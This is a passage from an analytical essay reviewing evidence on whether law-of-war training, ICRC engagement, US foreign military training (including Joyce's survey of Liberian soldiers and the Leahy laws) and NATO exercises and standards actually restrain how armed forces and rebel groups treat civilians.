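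But some of the 2018 evidence supports the older advice. Nuer cattle-herders in South Sudan, who fight for their communities and then go home, traditionally considered it wrong to kill women and children. After especially brutal raids in 2015, leaders redefined the other side's women and children as "government", and therefore undeserving of restraint. Some Dinka herders reinterpreted a spiritual ban on raping married women to justify raping unmarried ones, many of them still girls. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard feared this kind of reinterpretation. Leaders can't rewrite the Geneva Conventions so easily, although fighters can still ignore them.

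It therefore makes sense to use the law to set the standard and local values to give people a reason to follow it. Terry and McQuinn propose roughly this, though they didn't compare the behaviour of units taught only the law with that of units taught both. They base their argument on the Australian and Philippine surveys, on interviews and on the ICRC's experience.

A lesson in values can be very informal. During first-aid training for cattle-herders in South Sudan, an ICRC staff member asked some young men to explain the rules of wrestling, a sport that marks the passage to manhood. He then pointed to an old woman and asked whether they could challenge her to a match. The young men laughed, because women, children and old men were too weak to take part. He compared these groups to the people whom fighters must spare in war. The lesson was ingenious, but it is unknown whether anyone remembered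 it during the next raid.

Armies may also be open to teaching the law of war and military ethics together. The ethicist George Wilkes and the psychologist Magnus Lindén surveyed 25 law-of-war instructors and 32 military ethics instructors in ten countries, and found substantial support for this in both groups. The survey was a small pilot and did not test whether combined teaching works.

Appeals to honour are also better suited to preventing deliberate crimes than mistakes. When an American aircrew destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, they believed they were attacking a different building that insurgents had taken over. Military investigators found that the crew had failed to use their judgement when what they saw didn't match the description of the target, and that headquarters had given an inexperienced crew a mission beyond their ability. Professional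 pride in checking targets might have stopped the crew, but horror at bombing patients could not have, because they didn't know they were doing it.

### What restrains armed groups

The 2018 study sorted armed groups by how tightly their leaders controlled them. Terry and McQuinn found that the looser the organisation, the more its restraint depended on people outside it. They admit that the six groups they studied are too few to generalise from with much confidence.

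Colombia's FARC was more centralized than its smaller rival, the ELN. Both punished rape with death, and both seem to have committed far less of it than the country's paramilitaries. But the FARC carried out seven times as many massacres of civilians as the ELN and recruited four times as many children, more than its larger size would explain. Because the FARC was strictly disciplined, its fighters avoided crimes their leaders opposed but committed the ones they ordered. The two groups also disagreed about the law itself. The ELN wanted to "humanize" war, while the FARC preferred to end it and saw nothing wrong with recruiting fifteen-year-olds. A Red Cross delegate who wanted the FARC to stop recruiting children would have had to persuade its leaders, because better training would only have made its fighters follow the existing policy more faithfully.

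In northern Mali, two jihadist groups inspired by al-Qaeda held much the same beliefs but behaved quite differently. Tuareg separatists drove out the state in 2012, and jihadists then took over from them. Ansar Dine controlled the region of Kidal, and the Movement for Unicity and Jihad in West Africa (MUJAO) controlled Gao. Ansar Dine banned forced marriage and the taking of foreign hostages, while MUJAO practised both and had a record of suicide attacks and of mistreating detainees.

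The researchers Yvan Guichaoua and Ferdaous Bouhlel traced the difference largely to each group's local ties. Ansar Dine was mainly Tuareg and recruited heavily among Kidal's tribes, with whom its leaders had long-standing links. It also kept the region's existing Islamic judges, whose families had held the role for centuries. Those judges endorsed a decision not to use corporal punishment in Kidal. MUJAO's fighters came from across the region and had trained in camps based on al-Qaeda's manuals. In Gao, MUJAO appointed new judges and left most of the interpretation of its rules to its Islamic police. One resident described lashes for smoking and amputation for theft.

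This suggests that the ICRC could gain influence by talking to an armed group's judges as well as its commanders. Ansar Dine's judges could argue for mercy in terms the commanders already respected. But the judges' influence had limits. Ansar Dine showed less restraint outside Kidal, and its behaviour changed sharply after French troops arrested alleged sympathisers, searched camps and restricted access to some wells.

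The judges may also have mattered less than the interviews suggest. Ansar Dine met little resistance when it took Kidal, which is in the only part of northern Mali with a Tuareg majority, so it may have had less need to frighten people. Gao had a history of ethnic violence, and MUJAO took sides in it. Comparing two groups can't separate the influence of the judges from the advantages of ruling a friendlier town.

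Among South Sudan's cattle-herders, authority was even more scattered. Chiefs could set compensation for killings, prophets could threaten spiritual punishment, and rich cattle owners could supply or withhold ammunition. In 2012 a chiefs' court near Rumbek imposed much heavier penalties on raiders who had attacked without the customary warning, which gives women and children time to flee. The custom resembles the treaty rule on warnings, and the chiefs could enforce it without mentioning the treaty.

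Local people don't always favour restraint, though. In Mali and Colombia, some communities asked armed groups to use violence against suspected criminals. Even where a community has restrained fighters, outside help can endanger the community by making it look partisan or attracting the fighters' attention.

### Signed promises and rebels who want recognition

Rebel groups can't sign the Geneva Conventions, which are open only to states. Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers them a substitute called a Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders sign a public promise, for example to stop using anti-personnel mines or to keep children out of combat, and agree to let Geneva Call monitor whether they keep it.

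When an armed group signs a public commitment, journalists and villagers can compare its conduct with what it promised. The ICRC's private conversations leave no public standard for that comparison. But a group that has already decided to give up landmines loses little by signing, so a good record afterwards doesn't prove that the signature caused it. A promise also means more when fighters obey the leaders who made it, so Terry and McQuinn consider such commitments most relevant to centralized groups.

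The political scientist Hyeran Jo argues in *Compliant Rebels* (2015) that rebels are more likely to respect the law if they want their own population or foreign governments to see them as legitimate. The conduct she examined included killing civilians, using child soldiers and letting the ICRC visit detainees. A movement that hopes to govern a recognised state has much more to lose from a bad reputation than a group that lives from looting.

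This sort of restraint can disappear as soon as it stops being useful. Jessica Stanton, another political scientist, studied the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda from 1994 to 2003. The group reduced its violence during peace negotiations, and each time mediation broke down, it became more violent than before.

If Jo is right, the ICRC's influence is also hard to measure. Groups that seek recognition would be more likely both to spare civilians and to admit the ICRC, so the groups it visits would look better behaved than others even if the visits achieved nothing.

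### How much credit does the ICRC deserve?

In April 2017, three armed forces were about to fight over the town of Kodok in South Sudan. All sides had warned the ICRC, which moved the patients and staff out of the hospital and padlocked its wooden doors. It also messaged contacts at several levels of each command, saying that the hospital must be respected "at all costs". Looters stripped the town, but when the staff returned, the padlocks were still in place and only items from the outer compound were missing.

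On further analysis, the ICRC concluded that commanders had protected the hospital largely because they wanted the population to stay. The ICRC's messages may have helped, but the same approach had failed to protect hospitals elsewhere, and looters took what they wanted from the ICRC's own compound in Kodok. The clearest lesson is that the commanders could evidently control looting when they wanted to, since their fighters looted everything around the hospital but left it alone, even though it had wooden doors.

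The ICRC could discuss Kodok publicly, but many of its other results stay secret. If a colonel replaces a brutal prison guard after a delegate's visit, he has no reason to announce it, and the delegate has promised not to. Failures stay hidden too. In October 2003, delegates visiting Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq found detainees held naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation, but the ICRC's private complaints were not enough to expose the abuse. The public learned of the visit and the complaints only in May 2004, when the ICRC's confidential report leaked after photographs of the abuse had already appeared.

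This secrecy limits even the ICRC's researchers. Terry and McQuinn left out everything the organisation had learned in confidence during its operations, and that material must include some of the best evidence on what its delegates achieve.

Comparing places where the ICRC works with places where it doesn't would not solve the problem, because the ICRC goes where wars are worst but gets in only where commanders are willing to talk. There is no reason to expect these two selection biases to cancel out.

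Another weakness of the research is that the ICRC commissioned much of it. ICRC staff wrote the 2004 study. Outside scholars did the fieldwork for the 2018 study, but an ICRC committee oversaw the project and, according to Kaplan and Bell, two of those scholars, ICRC staff combined the findings into the published report. This doesn't make the results untrustworthy, and the staff who wrote the 2004 study clearly felt free to criticise their employer. But their finding that the ICRC had no direct effect on fighters' readiness to apply the law deserves more confidence than the 2018 conclusion that its integration policy remained "highly pertinent", because an organisation has less reason to publish bad news about itself than good news.

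The ICRC could allow a better test without naming anyone. Before raising a complaint, delegates could record exactly what they were asking for and how likely they thought it was to happen. Independent reviewers, bound by the same confidentiality, could later check a random sample of complaints and publish only the totals. The totals would show how often commanders did what the ICRC asked, though not what they would have done unprompted.

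### Turning to governments

Since 2024 the ICRC has put more of its effort into the politicians above the soldiers. According to the ICRC's *From New York to Beijing*, it launched a global initiative in September 2024 with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa to increase political commitment to the law of war. This follows neglected advice from 2004, when Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard urged the ICRC to influence those who make abuses more likely by dehumanising the enemy.

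The participants split into seven working groups on subjects such as hospitals, naval warfare and civilian infrastructure. In November 2026 they published practical steps that more than 160 states had helped to develop (ICRC, *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war*, 2026). On 7 December a conference in Jordan adopted a declaration on behalf of the 133 states that had joined the initiative. The states called the human cost of today's wars "intolerable" (AsiaOne, *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war*, 2026).

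In the declaration, the signatories promised to support independent investigations, protect aid workers, reject dehumanising language and keep military AI under human control. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), they also agreed that the main problem is putting existing law into practice rather than a shortage of rules. The ICRC reached much the same conclusion about soldiers in 2004.

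So far the initiative has produced agreements and recommendations, and it is too early to look for an effect on the fighting. The count of 133 states measures only participation. At the same conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of persistent grave violations and widespread impunity, according to Ammon News' *World leaders call for stronger commitment to international humanitarian law*.

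The most promising part is the states' pledge to review and adjust their support for warring parties according to how well those parties obey the law. They promised to do this consistently, for all sides in all conflicts. Each government will presumably judge its own allies, and most are reluctant to admit that a partner has committed war crimes. But a government that arms and trains another army can threaten to stop, while the ICRC has no comparable threat.

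## Does training foreign armies spread restraint?

A government that trains another country's army can threaten to stop, and American law sometimes requires the United States to do so. The United States also tries to teach the soldiers it trains to respect civilians, and some evidence suggests that they learn this. Liberian soldiers with more American training were more likely to say that the army should put the people's security first, but their support for this fell when they heard about a president who ordered the army to stop a protest. Studies that compare countries have produced conflicting results on whether trained armies behave better or worse, and cannot easily separate the effects of training from the reasons a country received it.

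### Scale, aims and legal conditions

The United States spent almost $15 billion training over 2.3 million foreign military students between 1999 and 2016, according to Joyce, writing for the Modern War Institute. Inkstick Media (2022) counts 971,054 students without the country-wide programmes in Afghanistan and Iraq, so those two countries account for more than half of the students. In 2019, over 71,000 students came from 157 countries. American allies also train foreign soldiers, but on a smaller scale. Canada trained about 1,500 people from 56 countries in 2018, according to *Mixed Messages* (2021), a draft of Joyce's article on Liberian soldiers.

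The United States mostly wants partners who can fight terrorists or rebels without American troops. As in Afghanistan, it also has a strategic reason to care how they fight, because abuses can turn local people against the United States. In 2018, respect for human rights and civilian control of the military was a main stated aim of American training in 62 countries. The Pentagon pursues this aim most consistently in Africa. It tends to talk more vaguely of "professionalism" in the Middle East and Asia, where the United States has larger strategic interests.

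American law has required some of this teaching since 2017. Section 333 of Title 10, the part of the US legal code on the armed forces, covers most of the Pentagon's programmes for building up foreign forces. Each programme must include something that promotes respect for the law of war, human rights, the rule of law and civilian control. An earlier provision required teaching on human rights and civilian authority but did not mention the law of war.

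Section 333 doesn't say how long the teaching must last. *Security Assistance* (2019), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes three versions of the course. The basic one is a scripted two-hour block for units that don't expect combat, and the instructor needs no legal training. Military lawyers teach the longer versions, which typically take 8 or 16 hours. A separate law requires at least eight hours for every student at the Western Hemisphere Institute for Security Cooperation, the US Army's school for Latin American forces, and the school teaches ten. All of these figures are within the range that Western armies give their own soldiers in a year. But German and Canadian soldiers repeat the training the next year, and they serve in armies with working military courts.

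The Leahy laws forbid the United States to train or otherwise help a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. One law covers aid under the Foreign Assistance Act, and the other covers training that the Pentagon pays for. The State Department vets the units that apply. If reliable witnesses report that a battalion executed prisoners, for example, that battalion can't attend an American counterterrorism course, but another battalion from the same army still can.

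Congress has made a partial exception for human rights lessons. The Pentagon may teach them to a barred unit in the unit's home country, as long as anyone credibly linked to the abuse is excluded. The lessons can count towards the unit's rehabilitation, but they can't replace holding the culprits to account.

In principle, the Leahy laws give a commander a reason to prevent abuses even if he has no interest in the lessons. They also give him a reason to hide abuses, and they depend on someone reporting the abuse and the State Department believing the report. A unit in a remote district where nobody dares complain may pass vetting more easily than a better-behaved unit near the capital. GAO's *Human Rights* (2013) concluded that better guidance, monitoring and training could improve how officials applied the laws.

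### The American-built army in Liberia

On 14 April 1979 several thousand people in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, protested against a proposed increase in the price of rice. President William Tolbert ordered soldiers to fire on demonstrators marching towards his mansion, and more than 40 people died in the chaos that followed. The United States had by then been training the Liberian army for 18 years. It had taught soldiers to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders, and Tolbert's order made it impossible to do both. The soldiers obeyed, but many resented the order, and their resentment contributed to a coup the next year.

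Joyce uses the riots to introduce norm conflict, her term for when a soldier can follow one norm only by breaking another. Pentagon guidance implies that soldiers should then put people before governments. Joyce expected them to fall back on a third norm, cohesion, which means keeping the army united and loyal to its own members. Cohesion appeals to soldiers in a crisis because it also serves their interests. American courses strengthen it unintentionally, since months of drill and teamwork bind soldiers together whatever the lessons are about.

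The United States rebuilt the Liberian army from scratch after a civil war that ended in 2003. The private contractors who ran the early training believed that most Liberians already knew how to fire a rifle but not "when or at whom". They gave the first recruits, who arrived in 2006, three weeks of lessons on the law of war, human rights and civil-military relations. When money ran short, the State Department told them to cut this course first, although some teaching on norms continued throughout the programme.

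Recruits joined the Liberian army in eight groups between 2006 and 2015. The first three groups took the full series of American courses and the next two took part of it. The last three had only Liberian training, which was shorter and worse. In 2017 an American team visiting the training base found one working computer and no trace of the earlier course materials. Joyce could therefore compare soldiers in the same force who had received very different amounts of American training.

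### An order to stop a protest

Joyce surveyed 270 Liberian soldiers in December 2017, about 15% of the army, picked at random from the rosters of every unit. She then assigned them at random to two groups. One group heard a story in which business owners go on strike over a tariff increase and people protest in the streets. The police are managing, but the president wants to send a forceful message and tells the army to stop the protests. The military commander refuses. Senior Liberian officers helped write the story, based on a real dispute that year, and considered the president's order clearly illegal.

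These soldiers then chose between three opinions: the order was illegal and the army was right to stay out, the order was legal and the army should have gone in, or it didn't matter as long as the army followed its commander and stuck together. The control group heard no story and answered a question about peacekeeping, whose third option was that it didn't matter as long as the army carried out the mission successfully. Joyce treated choosing the third option in either question as a rough sign that a soldier put cohesion first.

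Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how strongly they agreed that the army should put the people's security above the government's. Soldiers who had heard the story scored nearly a quarter of a point lower on average and were about twice as likely to choose the cohesion option. The story had no reliable effect on the whole group's support for democracy or rejection of army rule.

The story affected soldiers with American training more, making them less willing to put the people's security first and more likely to choose cohesion. Among soldiers without American training, its only statistically significant effect was to reduce support for one-party rule, which is what a human rights instructor would have hoped for.

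By contrast, among the 144 soldiers who heard no story, those with more American training more strongly supported democracy and putting the people first, even after adjustment for education, wealth and rank. Joyce (2022), in *Rethinking How the United States Trains Foreign Militaries*, adds that this support faded quickly among soldiers with less training. A study reported by The Conversation also found that foreign soldiers who studied in the United States learned democratic values.

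So the lessons seem to have had some effect on beliefs, which is evidence against the common explanation that American training fails because nobody absorbs it. Joyce reports the same main results on cohesion in the draft and in the published article in *International Security*.

### Reasons for caution about the Liberian results

In the story, the commander had refused to send in troops, so a soldier who chose to follow the commander and stick together was choosing to leave the protesters alone. Joyce acknowledges that a soldier who values cohesion won't necessarily abuse anyone, but in this story cohesion and human rights required the same action. The cohesion options in the two questions were also worded differently, so some of the doubling may be because "sticks together" appeals to soldiers more than "executes the mission successfully".

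The lower score on the people's security is better evidence, because both groups rated the same statement. But the control group heard nothing about protests. Any story about unrest might have led soldiers in a country with a recent civil war to favor the government's security more, even if the story included no illegal order. A second story, in which people protest and the president leaves the response to the police, would have shown how much of the drop in the score came from the conflict between norms.

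Joyce did find other signs that soldiers were worried about unity. Those who thought their own unit lacked team spirit were significantly more likely to choose the cohesion option after hearing the story. At the end of the survey, she asked everyone what the army's motto, "A Force for Good", meant to them. Soldiers who had heard the story more often gave answers about unity or permanence, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

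The comparison between trained and untrained soldiers is the weakest part of the study. Only 49 of the 270 soldiers had no American training, and only 22 of those heard the story. If soldiers' ratings typically differed from the average by about one point, which is plausible on a four-point scale, comparing those 22 with the 27 who didn't hear it would have a margin of error of more than half a point. That is over twice the size of the effect Joyce found in the army as a whole. The untrained soldiers could have reacted just as strongly as the trained ones without the survey detecting it.

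Trained soldiers also started with stronger support for putting people first, so their support could fall further. A larger drop doesn't mean they ended up caring less about civilians than the untrained soldiers did.

The training was also not assigned at random. The soldiers with the most American training had served longest and were more likely to be in command. Someone with eleven years in the army and a position to protect may worry more about a split in the ranks than a recent recruit does, whoever trained him. Joyce considers growing attachment to the army a likely explanation for her result. If she is right, long service under Liberian or Chinese instructors might have had the same effect.

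Joyce can more easily answer the objection that the less committed early recruits had left. The army renewed contracts automatically, so soldiers who wanted to leave had to desert. The mix of recruitment groups in her sample was also close to the original mix.

Her main practical advice is to build institutions, such as military courts, that can rule on whether an order is legal. In 2017 Liberia still had no functioning military justice system, so a soldier who refused an illegal order had no reliable authority to back him. She also advises trainers to state clearly which norm takes priority, something American officers often avoid doing. Some privately called the issue a "third rail", and one defence official said that foreign soldiers who asked about illegal orders might get "54 different answers".

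The Liberian case gives some reason to doubt that clearer teaching would be enough. Joyce's interviews and her review of the curriculum indicate that instructors there taught soldiers to put people first and to obey only legal orders, but the trained soldiers' support still fell. When she asked two Liberian officers what they would do if the norms conflicted, they immediately answered "Egypt," meaning 2011, when the Egyptian army declined to fire on protesters and let the president fall. Two years later the same army overthrew his elected successor, and severe repression followed.

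### Coups and abuses across many countries

The best-known warning about foreign training concerns coups. In *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, Savage and Caverley (2017) studied American training around the world from 1970 to 2009, focusing on International Military Education and Training (IMET), a programme that sends foreign officers on American courses partly to teach them respect for civilian rule. The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem* reports their raw count of 275 military-backed coups, 165 of which came the year after the country's forces had received such training.

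Those 165 coup attempts occurred over 3,274 country-years of training (one country receiving training in one year), a rate of about 5%, compared with 2.7% where there had been no training. Savage and Caverley's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* (2017) reports a fuller statistical analysis, which estimated that training doubled an average country's yearly risk from 1% to 2%. So even if training caused the whole increase, it would add about one coup attempt per hundred country-years, which is a small chance of a very bad outcome.

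They argue that training makes an army stronger relative to its government. An officer comes home with skills and prestige that help him win over others, and perhaps with less patience for corrupt politicians. In Mali, Amadou Sanogo led the 2012 coup after taking several courses in the United States. European training carries the same risk. In Guinea, four German-trained officers seized power in 2008 within hours of the president's death, and discussed their plans in German to keep them secret.

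After the coup in Mali, the head of the US military's Africa Command said American trainers had probably not spent enough time on "values, ethics and military ethos". If Savage and Caverley are right, more ethics teaching would do little good, because the danger comes from making the army more powerful. But their finding may not apply to American training in general. The political scientist Theodore McLauchlin and colleagues examined the many other American programmes and found a different pattern. An Inkstick Media article cites this as a reason for reformers to concentrate on IMET. Perhaps IMET differs because foreign governments use it for the ambitious officers they expect to promote, who are also best placed to lead a coup.

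Coups are also only indirect evidence about restraint, because an army can overthrow a president without hurting many people, or obey one who orders a massacre. In Joyce's terms, some coups may even happen because soldiers chose the public over the government.

Research on abuses is divided too. Joyce cites Wayne Sandholtz's 2016 article on American military assistance, and a 2020 article by Patricia Sullivan, Leo Blanken and Ian Rice on countries recovering from war, as evidence that abuses often accompany security assistance. Carol Atkinson (2006) and Tomislav Ruby and Douglas Gibler (2010) reached more favourable conclusions. Atkinson studied American military contacts between 1972 and 2000, and Ruby and Gibler studied foreign officers at American military colleges, but both studies focused mainly on whether countries became more democratic. Some of the disagreement may therefore come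 from comparing different outcomes and different kinds of assistance, since weapons for an army that has just won a civil war are unlikely to have the same effect as a year at a staff college.

Joyce's doctoral dissertation, *Exporting Might and Right*, compares African countries between 1999 and 2010. Countries that received more American training tended to have less repression and less military interference in politics, especially at high levels of training. But countries where training increased rapidly tended to do worse. Joyce suggests this is because soldiers gain military skill faster than they absorb restraint.

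### Which countries and soldiers get trained

The United States doesn't choose its training partners at random. Joyce, McLauchlin and Seymour point out in *Train the World* that research on the effects of training has largely overlooked which countries receive it. This could account for much of the disagreement about those effects.

Suppose training has no effect on coups in a hundred countries. Fifty are fragile and have a 6% chance of a coup each year, and fifty are stable and have a 1% chance. If the United States trains forty of the fragile countries and ten of the stable ones, the yearly chance of a coup will average 5% in trained countries and 2% in untrained ones, so training will appear to cause coups. If it trains ten fragile countries and forty stable ones, the figures will be reversed and training will appear to prevent coups.

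Both kinds of selection happen in practice. American lessons on human rights and civilian control go mostly to places where officials worry about weak or abusive armies, including nearly 90% of African countries in a typical year. That makes trained armies look worse than others. But the Leahy laws exclude units with known abuses, and the United States usually cuts off funds after a coup. Removing some of the worst offenders from the trained group makes training look better. Researchers can adjust for measured factors such as wealth and past coups, but adjusting for an ambassador's private opinion that the local army is about to collapse is much harder.

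The timing of training causes a similar problem. Scharpf (2020), in *Why Governments Have Their Troops Trained Abroad*, argues from Latin American evidence that governments first send a few soldiers abroad to show their commitment to the host country, then send more when they face a threat that their own instructors can't prepare soldiers for. A government facing a growing rebellion is likely both to request more training and to commit more abuses. The bad results that Joyce found after rapid increases in training in Africa could therefore come from the emergency that prompted the increases.

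Armies also select which individuals to train. The Colombian army, for example, sent officers on American courses because it was already preparing them for command. Lists of notorious graduates are therefore weak evidence of the training's effect. An open-source search by the Center for International Policy, cited in The Nation, found 33 American-trained officers who later committed human rights abuses. The true number is probably much higher, since most programmes don't have to report such cases.

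### Lessons from the School of the Americas

Some of the strongest evidence that foreign training can change soldiers' conduct shows it making their conduct worse. From 1946, the US Army's School of the Americas taught Latin American soldiers, many of whom served governments fighting left-wing rebels. In *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, Romero and Martin studied what happened when graduates took command in their home countries. They used differences in where trained commanders were posted, which they consider close to random. This guards against selection bias much better than comparing countries does.

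Areas under trained commanders had more operations directed at civilians, including forced disappearances, in which soldiers secretly seize people and deny holding them. Trained commanders made no more progress against armed groups than other commanders. Romero and Martin also read declassified manuals from the school. The manuals blurred the line between fighting rebels and controlling the population, though they contained no instructions to target civilians.

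*Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* (Scharpf and Savage, 2025) compares the effects of different types of course, using records of 22,000 attendances at the same school. Counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while conventional warfare courses helped keep civilians in control. This is probably because studying how to fight a foreign army directs officers' attention abroad, whereas studying rebels teaches them to see their own country's politics as a military problem.

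Modern American courses include human rights lessons that the Cold War courses mostly lacked, so these results don't show that today's training causes disappearances. But they suggest that officers learn from the whole course, including its assumptions about who the enemy is. Two hours on the law of war may have little effect if officers are taught in later tactical lessons to see every village as a source of rebels.

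### What the US government has measured

In 2019 GAO reported that neither the Pentagon nor the State Department had evaluated whether its human rights training worked. The Pentagon could not say how much of this training it provided. Its legal institute, which teaches the compulsory Section 333 courses, had no authority to enter data into the Pentagon's case-management system and kept its own records in a spreadsheet.

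The agencies collected some feedback through student surveys and reports that instructors wrote after each course. The reports on courses in Africa often discussed logistics. A survey of IMET graduates from 2007 to 2014 covered whether they understood human rights better than before, but not whether the training changed their behaviour.

Officials and outside experts also told GAO why the lessons might fail. Planners usually added the human rights course after designing the rest of an aid package, too late to adapt the course to the unit or its new weapons. The course was typically a separate classroom session, and State Department officials thought soldiers would learn more from practising how to run a checkpoint lawfully than from slides about treaties. The Latin American school already runs a similar exercise, a mock raid on a drug laboratory where students meet armed criminals, unarmed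 criminals and civilians.

Some problems were beyond any instructor's control. The partner country might never punish soldiers who broke the rules, or might lack the equipment and trained staff to aim precisely. Officials also admitted that the United States sometimes put its own security ahead of human rights.

GAO says the agencies have since carried out all three of its recommendations. The Pentagon introduced a new tracking system in October 2020, and the State Department sent Congress a plan for evaluating IMET the next month. In August 2021 the Pentagon reported how and when it would include human rights in its evaluations. But GAO had asked only for better records, a plan and a timeline, so the agencies could satisfy it without finding out whether any soldier behaved differently. In 2022 Joyce wrote that the government had not yet worked out how to measure its efforts to teach norms.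 Researchers who have delivered such training, writing in War on the Rocks, suspect that most programmes would pass a box-ticking evaluation whatever their long-term effect.

The Leahy laws could provide a better test. To apply them, the State Department already has to look for credible reports of abuse by particular units. Among units that passed vetting, it could compare the later records of those that took a course with the records of those still waiting for a place. The comparison would miss any abuse that the vetting misses, but it would at least measure how soldiers treated people after the training.

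## Do joint exercises and shared standards change how partners fight?

Armies also learn from each other outside formal courses. Soldiers may copy partners they respect, governments may agree on common written rules, and a coalition may make certain conduct a condition of taking part. There is some evidence for each, but no published study seems to link joint exercises to how the participants later treated civilians. NATO has a common standard for law-of-war training, which its members apply largely as they see fit. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have more clearly changed how allies operate, but their wish to keep fighting beside the United States has also weakened the treaties.

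### What armies pick up from each other

*Military Statecraft and the Use of Multinational Exercises in World Politics* (Wolfley 2021) analysed over a thousand multinational exercises from 1980 to 2016. After the Cold War, when major powers were less sure who their enemies and allies were, they held more exercises meant to change other armies or their relations with them, rather than to threaten anyone or rehearse a war.

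Wolfley's *Military Power Reimagined* (2021) explains that one aim of joint exercises is socialization, in which one military teaches its values to another. Those values need not be humane. In the mid-2000s, Russia led training events that taught its post-Soviet allies to protect their governments against popular uprisings. A soldier who learned that lesson would put the government's security above the people's, which is the opposite of what American instructors wanted in Liberia.

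Wolfley's data show why governments hold exercises, but not what soldiers learn from them. He warns that the effects are hard to measure, because researchers would need to know what would have happened without the exercise. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his book, *Military Statecraft and the Rise of Shaping in World Politics*, adds that he concentrated on ground forces. That focus leaves out the air crews who caused much of the civilian harm in Afghanistan.

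Exercises can also change shared doctrine. Staff officers from several countries work on the same problem, compare what worked and write down the best procedure. This seems to help them agree on which threats they face and how to respond, but armies that agree on threats can still disagree about how to treat prisoners.

The best evidence that long contact changes beliefs comes from NATO's work in Central and Eastern Europe after the Cold War. Gheciu (2005), in *Security Institutions as Agents of Socialization*, argues that NATO taught people in the Czech Republic and Romania liberal-democratic ideas about security, and that this often changed how they defined their country's identity and interests as well as how they behaved. The teaching worked when both sides accepted NATO as the teacher, the students identified with the Western community that NATO claimed to represent, and the two sides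 met systematically. A two-week exercise offers far less contact, and many armies would not accept the role of student.

The Czechs and Romanians also badly wanted to join NATO, which gave them a reason to learn even if the teaching didn't persuade them. *Regional Security as a Driver of Institutional Change in post-Communist Countries* treats socialization and the conditions for NATO membership as separate tools of influence. An article in NATO's *Legal Gazette* (2011) attributes the alliance's success in Eastern Europe to the promise of membership and easier entry to the European Union. The author doubted that the same approach would work in the Gulf states, which had no prospect of joining either. Talks there about hosting NATO troops had nearly all stalled over who could prosecute visiting soldiers.

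NATO's earlier history also suggests that contact alone isn't enough. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and Greek and Turkish officers seized power while their countries were members, after years of working with officers from democracies.

Gheciu studied democratic security norms, so even if persuasion mattered more than the promise of membership, we can learn little from her findings about conduct in battle. The effect of joint exercises on that conduct would be hard to study, since governments tend to exercise with armies they already trust or hope to win over. The best chance might be a coalition like the one in Afghanistan, where many national contingents fought under one command that tracked civilian casualties. Researchers could check whether contingents with more joint training caused less harm per incident, though they would have to account for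 some being sent to much more dangerous provinces.

### Legal problems in exercises

Exercises can at least give officers practice in applying the law with their allies. Locked Shields, a cyber-defence exercise held every year since 2010, originally had no lawyers. The organisers soon realised it should resemble real decision-making as closely as possible, so they added legal, political and media problems, according to NATO's *Legal Gazette* (2023).

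In the 2015 exercise, which involved about 400 people, national teams defended the computer networks of an invented country, Berelya, as a crisis grew into a full war. Their lawyers had to advise on who had launched an attack, whether a state controlled the group responsible, and whether Berelya could respond in self-defence. They also had to consider whether a strong military response would be out of proportion to damage that nobody could yet measure. This limit on self-defence is separate from the rule on civilian harm in an attack. Once the fighting began, the lawyers had to apply rules from 1977 to weapons that didn't exist then. The Czech team won the legal and media part, but a NATO team won the technical part, so the best network defenders did not necessarily get the best legal results.

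NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, designs larger exercises for the headquarters that would run an operation. Its staff invent countries with armies, economies, alliances and terrain. The headquarters responds with an operational plan and rules of engagement, and the centre's staff then disrupt the plan with events that require a quick decision.

In an exercise close to the kind that Jasutis and Mikova recommend, a legal problem might start with a report that an air strike has damaged a clinic. The operations staff want to know whether the next strike can go ahead, a journalist is asking about casualties, and someone playing a Red Cross delegate wants access to the wounded. The legal adviser has to find out what the intelligence staff knew about the building while the others wait.

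The ICRC sometimes sends its own people to play this part. It joined NATO's Trident Juncture exercise in 2015, and its delegates have taken part in US Army exercises at Fort Polk, Louisiana. A delegate who has negotiated at real checkpoints will probably ask harder questions than an actor with a script. Officers also learn what the ICRC does before they meet it in a war.

These exercises mainly reach staff officers, so they are useful for planned air strikes, which headquarters approve. They wouldn't reach a patrol commander like those in the Australian inquiry. The commander of the headquarters being trained also sets the training objectives, so a commander with little interest in the law may get few legal problems to solve.

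### How NATO adopts a standard and checks it

NATO members may accept all or part of a standardization agreement (STANAG) and may attach reservations. NATO (2022) sets out the procedure in a directive on standardization documents.

The idea for a standard can come from an alliance summit or from anyone who sees a need. In the second case, members say whether they agree it is needed and whether they have the staff to work on it. A working group then finds an existing standard or writes a new one, and each government studies what it would have to change, such as its equipment, courses or manuals.

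Each government can give one of six replies. In four of them, it agrees to ratify and implement the standard, now or later, with or without reservations. The other two are "not ratifying" and "not participating". If enough members agree and none objects, NATO's standardization office asks them for final approval through a silence procedure, meaning that it issues the standard if nobody objects within ten working days. NATO must review each standard at least every five years.

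Checking whether members have done what they promised is much less formal. Governments report their own progress through an online tool, and the responsible committee can encourage them to do more. The directive suggests that governments ask themselves whether a standard has entered their doctrine and training, whether anyone has tested it, and whether they apply it only in multinational operations and exercises. An army could therefore follow a NATO procedure when working with allies and a different one when operating alone.

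The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* acknowledges that national priorities also affect how quickly members act. CEPA, a think tank that has studied the alliance's digital standards, finds that members agree standards are important but implement them differently.

NATO has a stronger check when it assesses particular units. According to its *Standardization* (2022), NATO uses its standards to evaluate whether units can carry out their missions, and it needed them to certify units for the NATO Response Force, its rapid-reaction force until 2024. A government that wants its battalion in such a force has good reason to prepare it properly.

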